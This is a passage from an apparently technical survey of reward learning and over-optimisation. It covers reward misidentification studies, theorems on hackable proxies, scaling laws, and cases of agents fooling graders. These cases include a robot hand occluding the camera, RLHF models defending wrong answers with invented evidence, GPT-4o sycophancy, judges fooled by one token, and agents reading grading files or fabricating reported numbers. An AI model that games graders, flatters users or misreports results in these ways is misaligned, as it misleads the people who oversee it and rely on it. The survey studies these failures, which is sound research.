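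The failure rate on varied laundry and espresso also roughly halved. Both tasks combined rewards with human corrections, so we can't tell from them how much the rewards contributed. The T-shirt task is better evidence, because the robot got no corrections and still became 50% more productive, mainly by working faster. In another test, the robot learned to fold a shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time. The paper credits this to reinforcement learning without corrections, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test. The paper is also inconsistent about the 600 box episodes, which the main text describes as the robot's own attempts and the appendix describes as demonstrations.

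PPO did far worse than this method when the team trained it on the same T-shirt data. PPO works best with fresh attempts after every few updates, so the test put it at a disadvantage, but anyone training a real robot with PPO would face the same problem. Because people supplied the success labels, the robot had no learned success classifier to exploit. It could still have learned from errors in the value function, such as overestimates of progress.

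### Qwen-UI-Agent, a larger system from 2026

Alibaba's team trained Qwen-UI-Agent with the same basic sequence, but had other AI agents do much of the work between rounds. Under human supervision, these agents wrote tasks, set up the software, built checks, analysed failures and planned the next round. After several rounds of filtering, the team trained separate experts for phones, desktops and the web, and merged them into one model. The team also mixed in a few general questions that the starting model already answered correctly, which preserved the model's general abilities much better than questions it got wrong.

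The agent then goes through two kinds of reinforcement learning. The first works on single actions and targets six recurring kinds of error, which imitating successful attempts doesn't directly discourage. The second works on whole tasks, some longer than 100 steps, in up to about 10,000 simulated environments at once. This training favours tasks the agent sometimes completes and replaces those it has mastered with harder ones.

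Simulated phones reproduce pop-ups, login problems and network failures poorly, so the agent also trains on more than 100 real phones. A judge reads each attempt on these phones and separates failures caused by the agent from those caused by the environment. Without that step, the agent would lose reward for good decisions whenever an app went down. When the next action is a payment or a login, the system can hand control to the user.

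The finished agent completed 79.5% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld, and 92.2% on a test with real phones. The team built the phone test itself and trained the agent on the same kind of set-up, so that score may overstate the agent's ability. These overall scores also don't measure how much each stage contributed. On OSWorld-v2, which has longer tasks, the agent earned 40.0% of the available partial credit but finished only 13.9% of the tasks.

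## Wrong rewards and what optimisation does to them

In the checkout example, the reward model gave 2 points for paying with the filter box ticked, when the correct score was −1. Errors like this come from the data and assumptions behind a reward model. Accuracy tests often miss them because the test attempts usually come from the same source as the training attempts.

### Cues that accompany success

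*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) studied such errors on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The conditions were favourable to reward learning, because each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons that a program had labelled using the true reward, and the model's input contained everything needed to calculate that reward. The researchers then trained some agents on the learned reward and others on the true one.

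| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

On all three tasks, the learned reward gave the unsuccessful agents higher scores than the successful ones (45 against 3 in Reacher), so reinforcement learning was not at fault.

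In almost all the Feeding data, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its actual distance to the mouth and its signed distance, which becomes negative behind the head, shrank together. The reward model learned that a lower signed distance is better. It therefore scored a spoon behind the patient's head higher than a spoon in the mouth, and the agent moved the spoon behind the head.

The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. In the training data, reward was slightly higher when the joints moved fast, and the reward model learned this weak correlation. The agent then spun far faster than any arm in the data, so a small error in the reward model produced a large score.

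This is the causal confusion described earlier for imitation, where a policy brakes because the dashboard light is on. The consequences are worse in a reward, because reinforcement learning pushes the agent to produce as much of the misleading cue as it can. For language models, *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists reward models that associate long answers with accurate ones and agreement with helpfulness.

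Removing the irrelevant inputs (joint angles and speeds) drastically improved results in Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading cue came from the spoon's position, which the true reward depends on. In Itch Scratching, neither more data nor a larger reward model was enough. Performance rose only when the researchers added an input for whether the robot had just scratched the spot, which the reward model had failed to infer from positions and forces.

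### Wrong assumptions about annotators

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that an annotator weighs every step equally and errs more often when two attempts are close. Tien and colleagues simulated annotators with a more general formula, where $H$ is the number of steps:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(b\sum_{t=1}^{H} g^{\,H-t}\left(r_t^A - r_t^B\right)\right)$$

A large $b$ means few mistakes. If $g$ is below 1, earlier steps count for less than later ones. With $g = 0.99$, a step 100 steps before the end has 37% of the weight of the last one. This roughly resembles the judgement of an annotator who mostly remembers how a recording ended.

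The experiments used four imperfect annotators. One made the random errors that Bradley-Terry predicts, one discounted early steps, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. These errors left the reward models' test accuracy high but made the trained agents much worse. For the first and third annotators, the reward models were at least as accurate as one trained on perfect labels. Since the first annotator matched the Bradley-Terry model exactly, choosing the right model of the annotator isn't enough by itself to prevent this problem.

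The third case matters because many projects drop pairs in which neither attempt is better. An annotator who skips every pair of failed coffee orders never records that buying unwanted filters is worse than leaving with an empty basket.

### Consequences that nobody labelled

A reward model can't learn about things that its input leaves out. In another set of Feeding runs, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, and the agent's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent with the same restricted view succeeded 99.0% of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the learned reward rather than from the agent's restricted view.

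Annotators can see other consequences but aren't asked about them. Someone who checks only whether the shopper got the right coffee won't record that the agent also signed her up for marketing emails. The reward model then has no basis for penalising the sign-up, however many such labels it is trained on.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts such errors into three types, using hand-written rewards. A reward can give the right considerations the wrong weights. It can measure the wrong thing, such as average speed instead of commuting time. It can also cover too small an area. A city that monitors congestion only on its highways may push traffic onto local streets. Annotation guidelines can also contain all three errors.

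### New agents trained on finished reward models

A reward model also scores behaviour unlike anything in its training data. The agent trained alongside it may never reveal this, because that agent's own attempts supplied the data. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* therefore trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train new agents from scratch. It then measured all the agents by the true reward, which had also supplied the comparisons used to train the reward model.

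One test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that earns reward for speed and loses some for effort. Every reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons, but the first agent's training ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps. For each training length, the researchers made ten reward models and trained five new agents on each. When the first agent trained for longer, it performed better, but the new agents performed worse.

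The researchers suggest that the reward model was trained on too few examples of flailing to guide a new agent, which starts by flailing, towards good running. After 8 million steps, most of the labelled clips showed good running, and few showed the transition from bad to good. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and longer training had no such effect in a small grid world.

The problem is easier to see in a second grid world, which has 400 cells and a wall with a narrow gap that divides them into two rooms. The agent earns its reward by staying in the inner room. The first agents mostly stayed there, so the outer room had few labels, and the reward network gave some outer cells higher scores than any inner cell. Some of the new agents did better than the first ones, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five reward models removed these failures without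 changing how the first agents performed, so a developer who watched only those agents would have seen no difference between the single model and the average.

In HalfCheetah, the labels came mostly from good running, and the reward model seems to have scored bad running incorrectly. This is the reverse of Christiano and colleagues' Pong test, where the labels came only from clumsy play.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) had better results. It used feedback to correct reward functions, then trained new agents on them in simulations of traffic, blood-glucose control and a pandemic. The new agents were close to optimal in all three. In the glucose task, however, performance got worse when training continued for many more steps than the researchers had used while repairing the reward.

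### Is there a proxy that can't be hacked?

Since no dataset covers everything, a developer might settle for a proxy that misses some distinctions but never points the wrong way. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's average true return and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy return. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

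$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two rewards are hackable if there is a pair of policies, $\pi'$ and $\pi$, such that switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Even then, two policies may have equal value under one reward and different values under the other.

Policies A, B and C below handle the coffee order in three different ways. The proxy is an accurate success label, which is 1 for a correct order and 0 for anything else.

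| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: buys only the right bag | 1 | 1 |
| B: leaves without buying | 0 | 0 |
| C: buys the right bag and the filters | −1 | 0 |
| D: acts like A 40% of the time and like C 60% | −0.2 | 0.4 |

With only policies A, B and C available, the rewards are unhackable because the proxy never reverses a true ranking, although it does not distinguish B from C. Adding policy D makes them hackable, since moving from B to D raises the agent's proxy reward from 0 to 0.4 while lowering its true reward from 0 to −0.2. Every label in this example is correct, but the proxy gives harmless and harmful failures the same reward, so it rewards the agent for taking risks.

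Skalse and colleagues prove that almost all pairs of rewards are hackable. When an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value, which makes it useless for training.

The proof rests on the fact that average return is a weighted sum,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

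where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and each reward rises steadily in one direction, like a tilted plane. If two planes tilt in different directions, some moves go up on one and down on the other. When the available policies fill the space around some point, at least one of those moves leads to a real policy.

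This means no simpler proxy is safe to optimise without limit. The result still holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, because each set still fills some region of policy space.

The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and a continuous range of policies. For any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, a useful unhackable proxy exists. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or doesn't clean each of three equally valuable rooms. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then earns more reward than cleaning the other two rooms. A language model samples its actions from probabilities that training adjusts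 continuously, so it is much closer to the theorem's case than to the robot's.

The definition doesn't account for how likely an agent is to find the bad policy or how much harm that policy would do. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy may never lead to hacking. Because nearly every useful proxy is hackable, the definition also can't distinguish good proxies from bad ones. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical standard, in which the proxy must correlate with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy, such as typical human driving. Hacking occurs when an agent optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

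### Measuring over-optimisation

Researchers have to measure how far an agent can be optimised before the two rewards diverge. Asking people to grade the agent at every stage of training would be very expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the "gold" reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of text answers, marking the answer this model scored higher as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

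They then optimised a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by best-of-n or by PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

Two formulas fit the gold score. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ for the distance from the starting policy,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

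The starting policy scores 0, and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold score. A larger $\alpha$ means a faster initial gain, and a larger $\beta$ means that the proxy's errors catch up sooner. ($\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL penalty here.)

With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the first formula becomes $d - 0.25d^2$. Its slope, $1 - 0.5d$, reaches zero at $d = 2$. The last row of the table, calculated from the earlier KL formula, gives the number of attempts best-of-n would need.

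| Distance $d$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL (nats) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| True reward | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Attempts per task | 1 | 6 | 150 | 22,000 | 24 million |

The true reward peaks at 4 nats and falls back to zero at 16. Between those points the agent is over-optimised, but it still does better than it did at the start, so it isn't hacking by the standard in *Correlated Proxies*. Best-of-n needs 24 million attempts at one task to reach 16 nats, and few developers would make that many. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and without a penalty its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

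For reinforcement learning, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$ put the peak at $d = e \approx 2.7$, a KL of about 7 nats, with a true reward of 1.36. The reward returns to zero at about 55 nats. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because each formula has its own coefficients, but the shapes of the curves are. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n loses its whole gain at 4 times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

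Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested its predictions beyond that range, with up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold for very small changes, because its slope at $d = 0$ is infinite.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, partly because an agent can change in ways that increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward. A KL limit that works for one method, such as 4 nats, is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

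### The effects of model size and data

Over-optimisation was milder with larger proxies. For reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as proxy size increased. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In the worked example, halving $\beta$ to 0.125 would double the peak reward from 1 to 2 and move the peak from 4 nats to 16.

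More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Using four times as much data improved the proxies, but making four passes over the same data instead of one did not. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are about equally robust, whatever their size. But in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments, a reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy trained a worse agent than one with 98.5%. Developers who train agents that act over many steps should probably give more weight to the robot result, since those agents could reach states far outside the labelled data.

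Gao and colleagues couldn't describe the effect of data with a neat formula. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

Optimisation resembles picking the best of many random draws. If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of $n$ answers is on average at most $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ standard deviations above the mean. $M$ comparisons can cover at most $2M$ answers, so the data can't support a better choice than the best of those. A KL budget of $K$ sets a separate limit of $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations, and the lower of the two limits applies.

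With 10,000 comparisons, the two limits meet at about 9.9 nats, if every answer in the data is relevant to the task. A larger budget can't raise the ceiling and risks over-optimisation. With a million comparisons, the limits meet at about 14.5 nats, so a hundred times as many labels justify a budget only about 50% larger.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded each proxy's highest gold score under best-of-n, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so for that proxy the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. The pattern also held with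 noisy labels, a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking.

The theory treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, whereas real reward models generalise from one answer to similar ones. The experiments used only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates reinforcement learning, not reinforcement learning itself. The researchers found each peak using the gold model, which developers don't have.

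### Why the true reward falls

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues distinguish several mechanisms, two of which matter most here.

The first is selection for luck. Let the proxy score be $\hat x = x + z$, where $x$ is the true reward and $z$ is independent noise. If both follow bell curves centred on zero, then the expected true reward of an attempt with score $\hat x$ is

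$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \hat x] = \hat x\,\frac{\text{Var}(x)}{\text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(z)}$$

If the two variances are equal, an attempt with a score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and half of the apparent gain is luck. But a higher score still means a higher true reward on average, so this mechanism alone can never make the true reward fall.

The second mechanism can make the true reward fall. Optimisation leads the agent to behaviour that was rare or absent in the training data, where the proxy and the true reward no longer rise together. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. They think this mechanism causes most of the fall and is mainly what $\beta$ measures.

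Collecting fresh labels during optimisation should therefore reduce the damage. If developers retrain the proxy $k$ times at equal distances and the coefficients stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d \ln k$. Gao and colleagues derived this but didn't test it.

### When a KL penalty gives no protection

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, using a KL penalty to stop the agent before its gold score fell worked like stopping training early. At any given KL, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. Tien and colleagues tried a related penalty on departures from the reward model's training data, and their agent performed even worse.

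Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail completely in some cases. The result depends on the tail of the reward's error, or how quickly very large errors become rare. Errors with light tails fall off at least as fast as in an exponential distribution, while very large errors are still rare but much less so when the tails are heavy.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose the chance of an attempt scoring above $x$ is $1/x^2$, and the very high scores are all errors on attempts of ordinary quality. A score above a million then has a probability of $10^{-12}$. Now let the agent make such an attempt once in a thousand tasks and otherwise behave as before. Attempts that score above a million average two million, so its average score rises by about 2,000, and the KL is only

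$$0.001\,\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} + 0.999\,\ln 0.999 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}$$

The policy's true reward hardly changes. If it shifts towards still rarer and higher scores, the gain in score grows without limit while the KL shrinks towards zero, so no penalty per nat is large enough to stop it. If the chance of scoring above $x$ were $e^{-x}$ instead, the same change would require a KL of about 1,000 nats, and an ordinary penalty would prevent it.

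Kwa and colleagues show that some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward when the error is heavy-tailed, with no more true reward than the starting model. They also show that loosening the penalty leads to arbitrarily high true reward when the error is light-tailed. They searched existing reward models for extreme scores, and the results were consistent with light tails. A judge that gives scores between 0 and 1 can't have heavy tails. Heavy tails are a more realistic danger when rewards have no upper limit. For example, if a shopping agent earned a point for every pound it saved, one misread price could earn more points than a thousand real bargains.

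A reward with light tails can still be unsafe. In the checkout example, no score was higher than 2, but weakening the penalty still lowered the true reward because the error was tied to one bad action instead of being spread at random.

### Abrupt changes in more capable agents

Gao and colleagues' curves are smooth, but the true reward can also fall suddenly. Pan and colleagues tested nine wrong rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. For each reward, they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes, the largest at least a hundred times the smallest. Five of the nine rewards eventually lowered the true reward, four of them abruptly at a certain network size.

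In one traffic setting, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but it lengthened the average commute because the cars on the ramp stayed there.

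A developer who tested only the small networks would have had no reason to distrust the reward. The proxy and true rewards were strongly correlated in most of the nine cases, and the smaller networks hadn't learned the strategy that makes the two diverge.

Four of the rewards did no harm as networks grew. In Riverraid, for example, Pan and colleagues rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's score as the true reward. Larger networks shot less but scored higher because they flew better and passed more checkpoints. But longer training on another of these four rewards, in the same game, eventually lowered the true reward, so testing larger networks doesn't reveal every problem.

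Pan and colleagues wrote all nine rewards by hand, so their results don't show how often learned rewards lead to abrupt changes. Gao and colleagues found no abrupt change when they compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. Two sizes are too few to rule out abrupt changes, and a model writing one answer has less room to find a new strategy than one controlling traffic.

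### What later work on language models adds

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods in the DPO family, which train directly on comparisons, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human-written ones. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

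A judge can also fail when it is given the correct answer. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge saw the correct answer to each problem and graded the model's solutions. The true reward still collapsed during training. The researchers argue that hacked rewards often sit on sharp peaks, where a small change to an answer, such as special formatting, greatly changes the score. Their theory uses continuous actions rather than text, and it doesn't cover broad regions where the reward is consistently wrong.

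*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys reward models for reasoning tasks and reaches conclusions similar to those of the robot studies. Many of these models become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the problems changes. The survey also reports that process reward models are often better than outcome models at choosing among finished answers, but can suffer severe reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

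Nearly all of this evidence comes from single text answers. Choudhury's household agent got worse while its process reward kept rising, which suggests that agents that act over many steps follow a similar pattern, but this result can't show whether the same formulas apply to them.

### The case for moderate optimisation

These results don't mean that developers should avoid learned rewards. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell. Best-of-64 improved WebGPT, and most of Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents did better with a learned reward than with imitation alone. Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem is the most pessimistic result here, acknowledge that developers who took some care have usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

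In the worked best-of-n example, stopping anywhere between 1 and 9 nats keeps at least three quarters of the maximum gain, so developers don't need to find the peak exactly. But they need an independent measure of the true reward to find even this range, because the proxy score rises both before and after the peak.

That measure can still mislead if it is only an average. In the checkout example, filtering at a threshold of 1 raised the average true reward but also raised the chance of paying for the unwanted filters from 10% to 25%. That may be acceptable for a £2 pack of filters, but it wouldn't be for a payment where a mistake would seriously harm the user.

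## Agents that win the grader's approval without doing the task

An over-optimisation curve shows roughly when an agent's true reward starts to fall, but not how the agent keeps its score rising, which depends on the grader. Human graders miss what they can't see or don't have time to check, while an answer's wording can mislead model judges. Agents also exploit test programs, which contain no learned reward.

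### Human graders

The camera-angle trick mentioned earlier comes from OpenAI's 2017 work on learning from comparisons. A simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while people judged its attempts from video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. OpenAI responded by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

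Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. The annotator sees only an observation $o(\tau)$ of the trajectory $\tau$. From it she forms a belief $B$ about what really happened, and she judges the attempt by the return she expects:

$$\hat G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim B(\cdot \mid o(\tau))}\left[G(\tau')\right]$$

Suppose a correct coffee order is worth 1 and an order with the filters is worth −1. An annotator who sees only the thank-you page thinks the order is right with probability 0.8, so she estimates its value as $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The agent can also open an itemised receipt, with a penalty of 0.1 for the extra step.

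| What the agent does | True return | Her estimate | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the right bag and stops | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Buys the right bag and opens the receipt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves the filters ticked and stops | −1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0 |

Training on her estimates favours the second row. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up some true return to make its good work visible. If the shop offers no receipt, she rates the first and third rows equally, so her feedback gives the agent no reason to untick the box. Any small saving from skipping that step then favours the behaviour in the third row, which they call deceptive inflation.

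In this model, if the policy that looks best is not the best policy, it must provably have more overestimation than the best policy, less underestimation, or both. For any policy, the average estimate minus the average true return equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. This difference is larger for the policy that looks best, because it has a higher estimate and a lower true return than the best policy.

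The annotator in this model never revises her belief. A real annotator would trust the thank-you page less and lower her estimate for the third row, but only after she discovered the filters in a few orders.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used ordinary RLHF, with rewards from stand-ins for human judgement, to train language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They never told the models to mislead anyone. Paid evaluators then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared these decisions with the known answers.

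After training, the evaluators approved more answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 points for the programs. If a model gets half its answers wrong, a rise of 24 points means about 12 more false successes in every 100 answers. The trained model defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtly flawed arguments. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests evaluators thought of. More time might have helped the evaluators, but agent annotators are also short of time and have longer recordings to review.

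Users can also act as graders. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI said in May that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed can favour agreeable answers. It also believed that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

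That makes user ratings a plausible cause, but the update also changed other things, including the handling of memory and newer data, and OpenAI called its account an early assessment. The offline tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, though some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. None of the tests that decided the release measured sycophancy. A shopping agent could go wrong in the same way if users rated it on the thank-you page, days before the filters arrived.

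### Model graders

A model judge can accept a response that contains no answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response, and asked whether the response matched the correct answer. Some responses were only a punctuation mark or a phrase that would normally introduce careful reasoning. Judges often accepted them, and in the worst cases some large general-purpose models did so more than half the time.

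The researchers noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only short opening phrases, which the judge kept rewarding. As in Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics experiment, showing the judge the correct answer didn't prevent this. The judge had probably seen such phrases mostly at the start of real solutions.

False claims of success, like the one that fooled a judge in *AgentRewardBench*, become a habit only if training reinforces them. A case from a large production run suggests that training can reinforce writing aimed at a grader. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no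 reviewer. Anthropic traces the habit to environments whose prompts did mention one. The model also added excessive disclaimers and caveats to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. Honest answers often contain caveats, so this looks like the familiar error of rewarding a cue that accompanies good work. Anthropic doesn't report how often the model did either of these things or how much reward it gained.

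*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested related weaknesses in four deliberately flawed games. One involved proxy metrics, and in another the model evaluated itself. Models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

### Test code and simulated environments

A test program applies a fixed rule, so it has none of the mistakes that a reward model learns from annotators. If agents exploit test programs too, better annotation alone won't end reward hacking.

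In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek tasks such as analysing logs, building a data pipeline and speeding up code. Each model worked in a sandbox (an isolated computer) with a command line and Python. Every task had an honest solution, but the sandbox also contained shortcuts. An agent could read grading files, forge an intermediate result, alter the code that measured its performance, or pass a format check without doing the work. Thaman scored success and exploitation separately because an agent can reach the right answer by a shortcut.

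Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one task, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small model. It read the submission checker, which looked only for certain numbers in a report, and then made those numbers up. In 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning, the reasoning included an explicit rationale, usually about saving time.

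DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on imitation, while DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for V3, and its rate was higher in all four task families.

Thaman points out that this comparison is observational, because the two models differ in all of their later training. Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to exploit graders, or imitating well-behaved answers may have taught V3 not to. Testing the base model would help to separate these explanations. The lowest rates also look too precise. The paper describes ten instances of each six-step task family per model, or 60 scored steps, so a single exploit would be a rate of 1.7%. Yet it reports a rate of 0.4% for V3 in one family. This discrepancy is far too small to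 explain the overall gap, but it makes small differences between models unreliable.

Some of the exploits are also debatable, though inventing results is much harder to defend than reading other files in the task folder. The instructions didn't forbid reading those files, so an agent that finds an index there may reasonably think it is allowed to use it.

Harder tasks led agents to exploit shortcuts more often. On harder versions of the same tasks, a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12, while the available shortcuts stayed the same. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3%, and the two Claude models that had scored zero reached 1.8% and 1.2%. The increases for the Claude models could be due to chance, but no model's rate fell. When Thaman chained steps together, the rate jumped at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent couldn't check. Restricting file access and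 tightening the grader cut the average rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success almost unchanged.

Newer models still exploit tests. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

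The benchmark tests finished models, so it can't show how they learned to exploit graders. For *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) took small grid worlds that DeepMind researchers had designed in 2017, converted them to text, and tracked how agents learned in them. Each world has an observed reward, which the agent trains on, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. One world, Boat Race, is a miniature version of CoastRunners. The agent earns points for entering arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps.

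Çağatan and Zhao trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Before training, the models scored poorly on both the observed and the hidden reward. After training, the 7B and 14B models stepped back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. In another environment, a shortcut carried a penalty only when a supervisor was present. The 14B model scored about 40 on the observed reward there and 25 on the hidden one.

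The researchers blame a lack of exploration. A language model is competent enough to find a nearby source of reward immediately, so it never tries the alternative. Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory, a bonus for varied output and more precise credit for individual steps all failed to help. Each update also compared only four attempts, which were unlikely to include a rare lap.

Their own figures suggest a simpler reason in Boat Race, where the behaviour the designers wanted earned barely more than the exploit. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model, completed laps without any training in this world and earned an observed reward of 24. Stepping back and forth earned 22, so even an agent that discovered laps would have gained very little by switching.

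### What an agent learns from exploiting a grader

An agent that learns to fool one test may also start to behave differently elsewhere. In 2024, Anthropic studied how simple specification gaming could develop into tampering with the reward itself. In November 2025, it published a study closer to ordinary training, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues).

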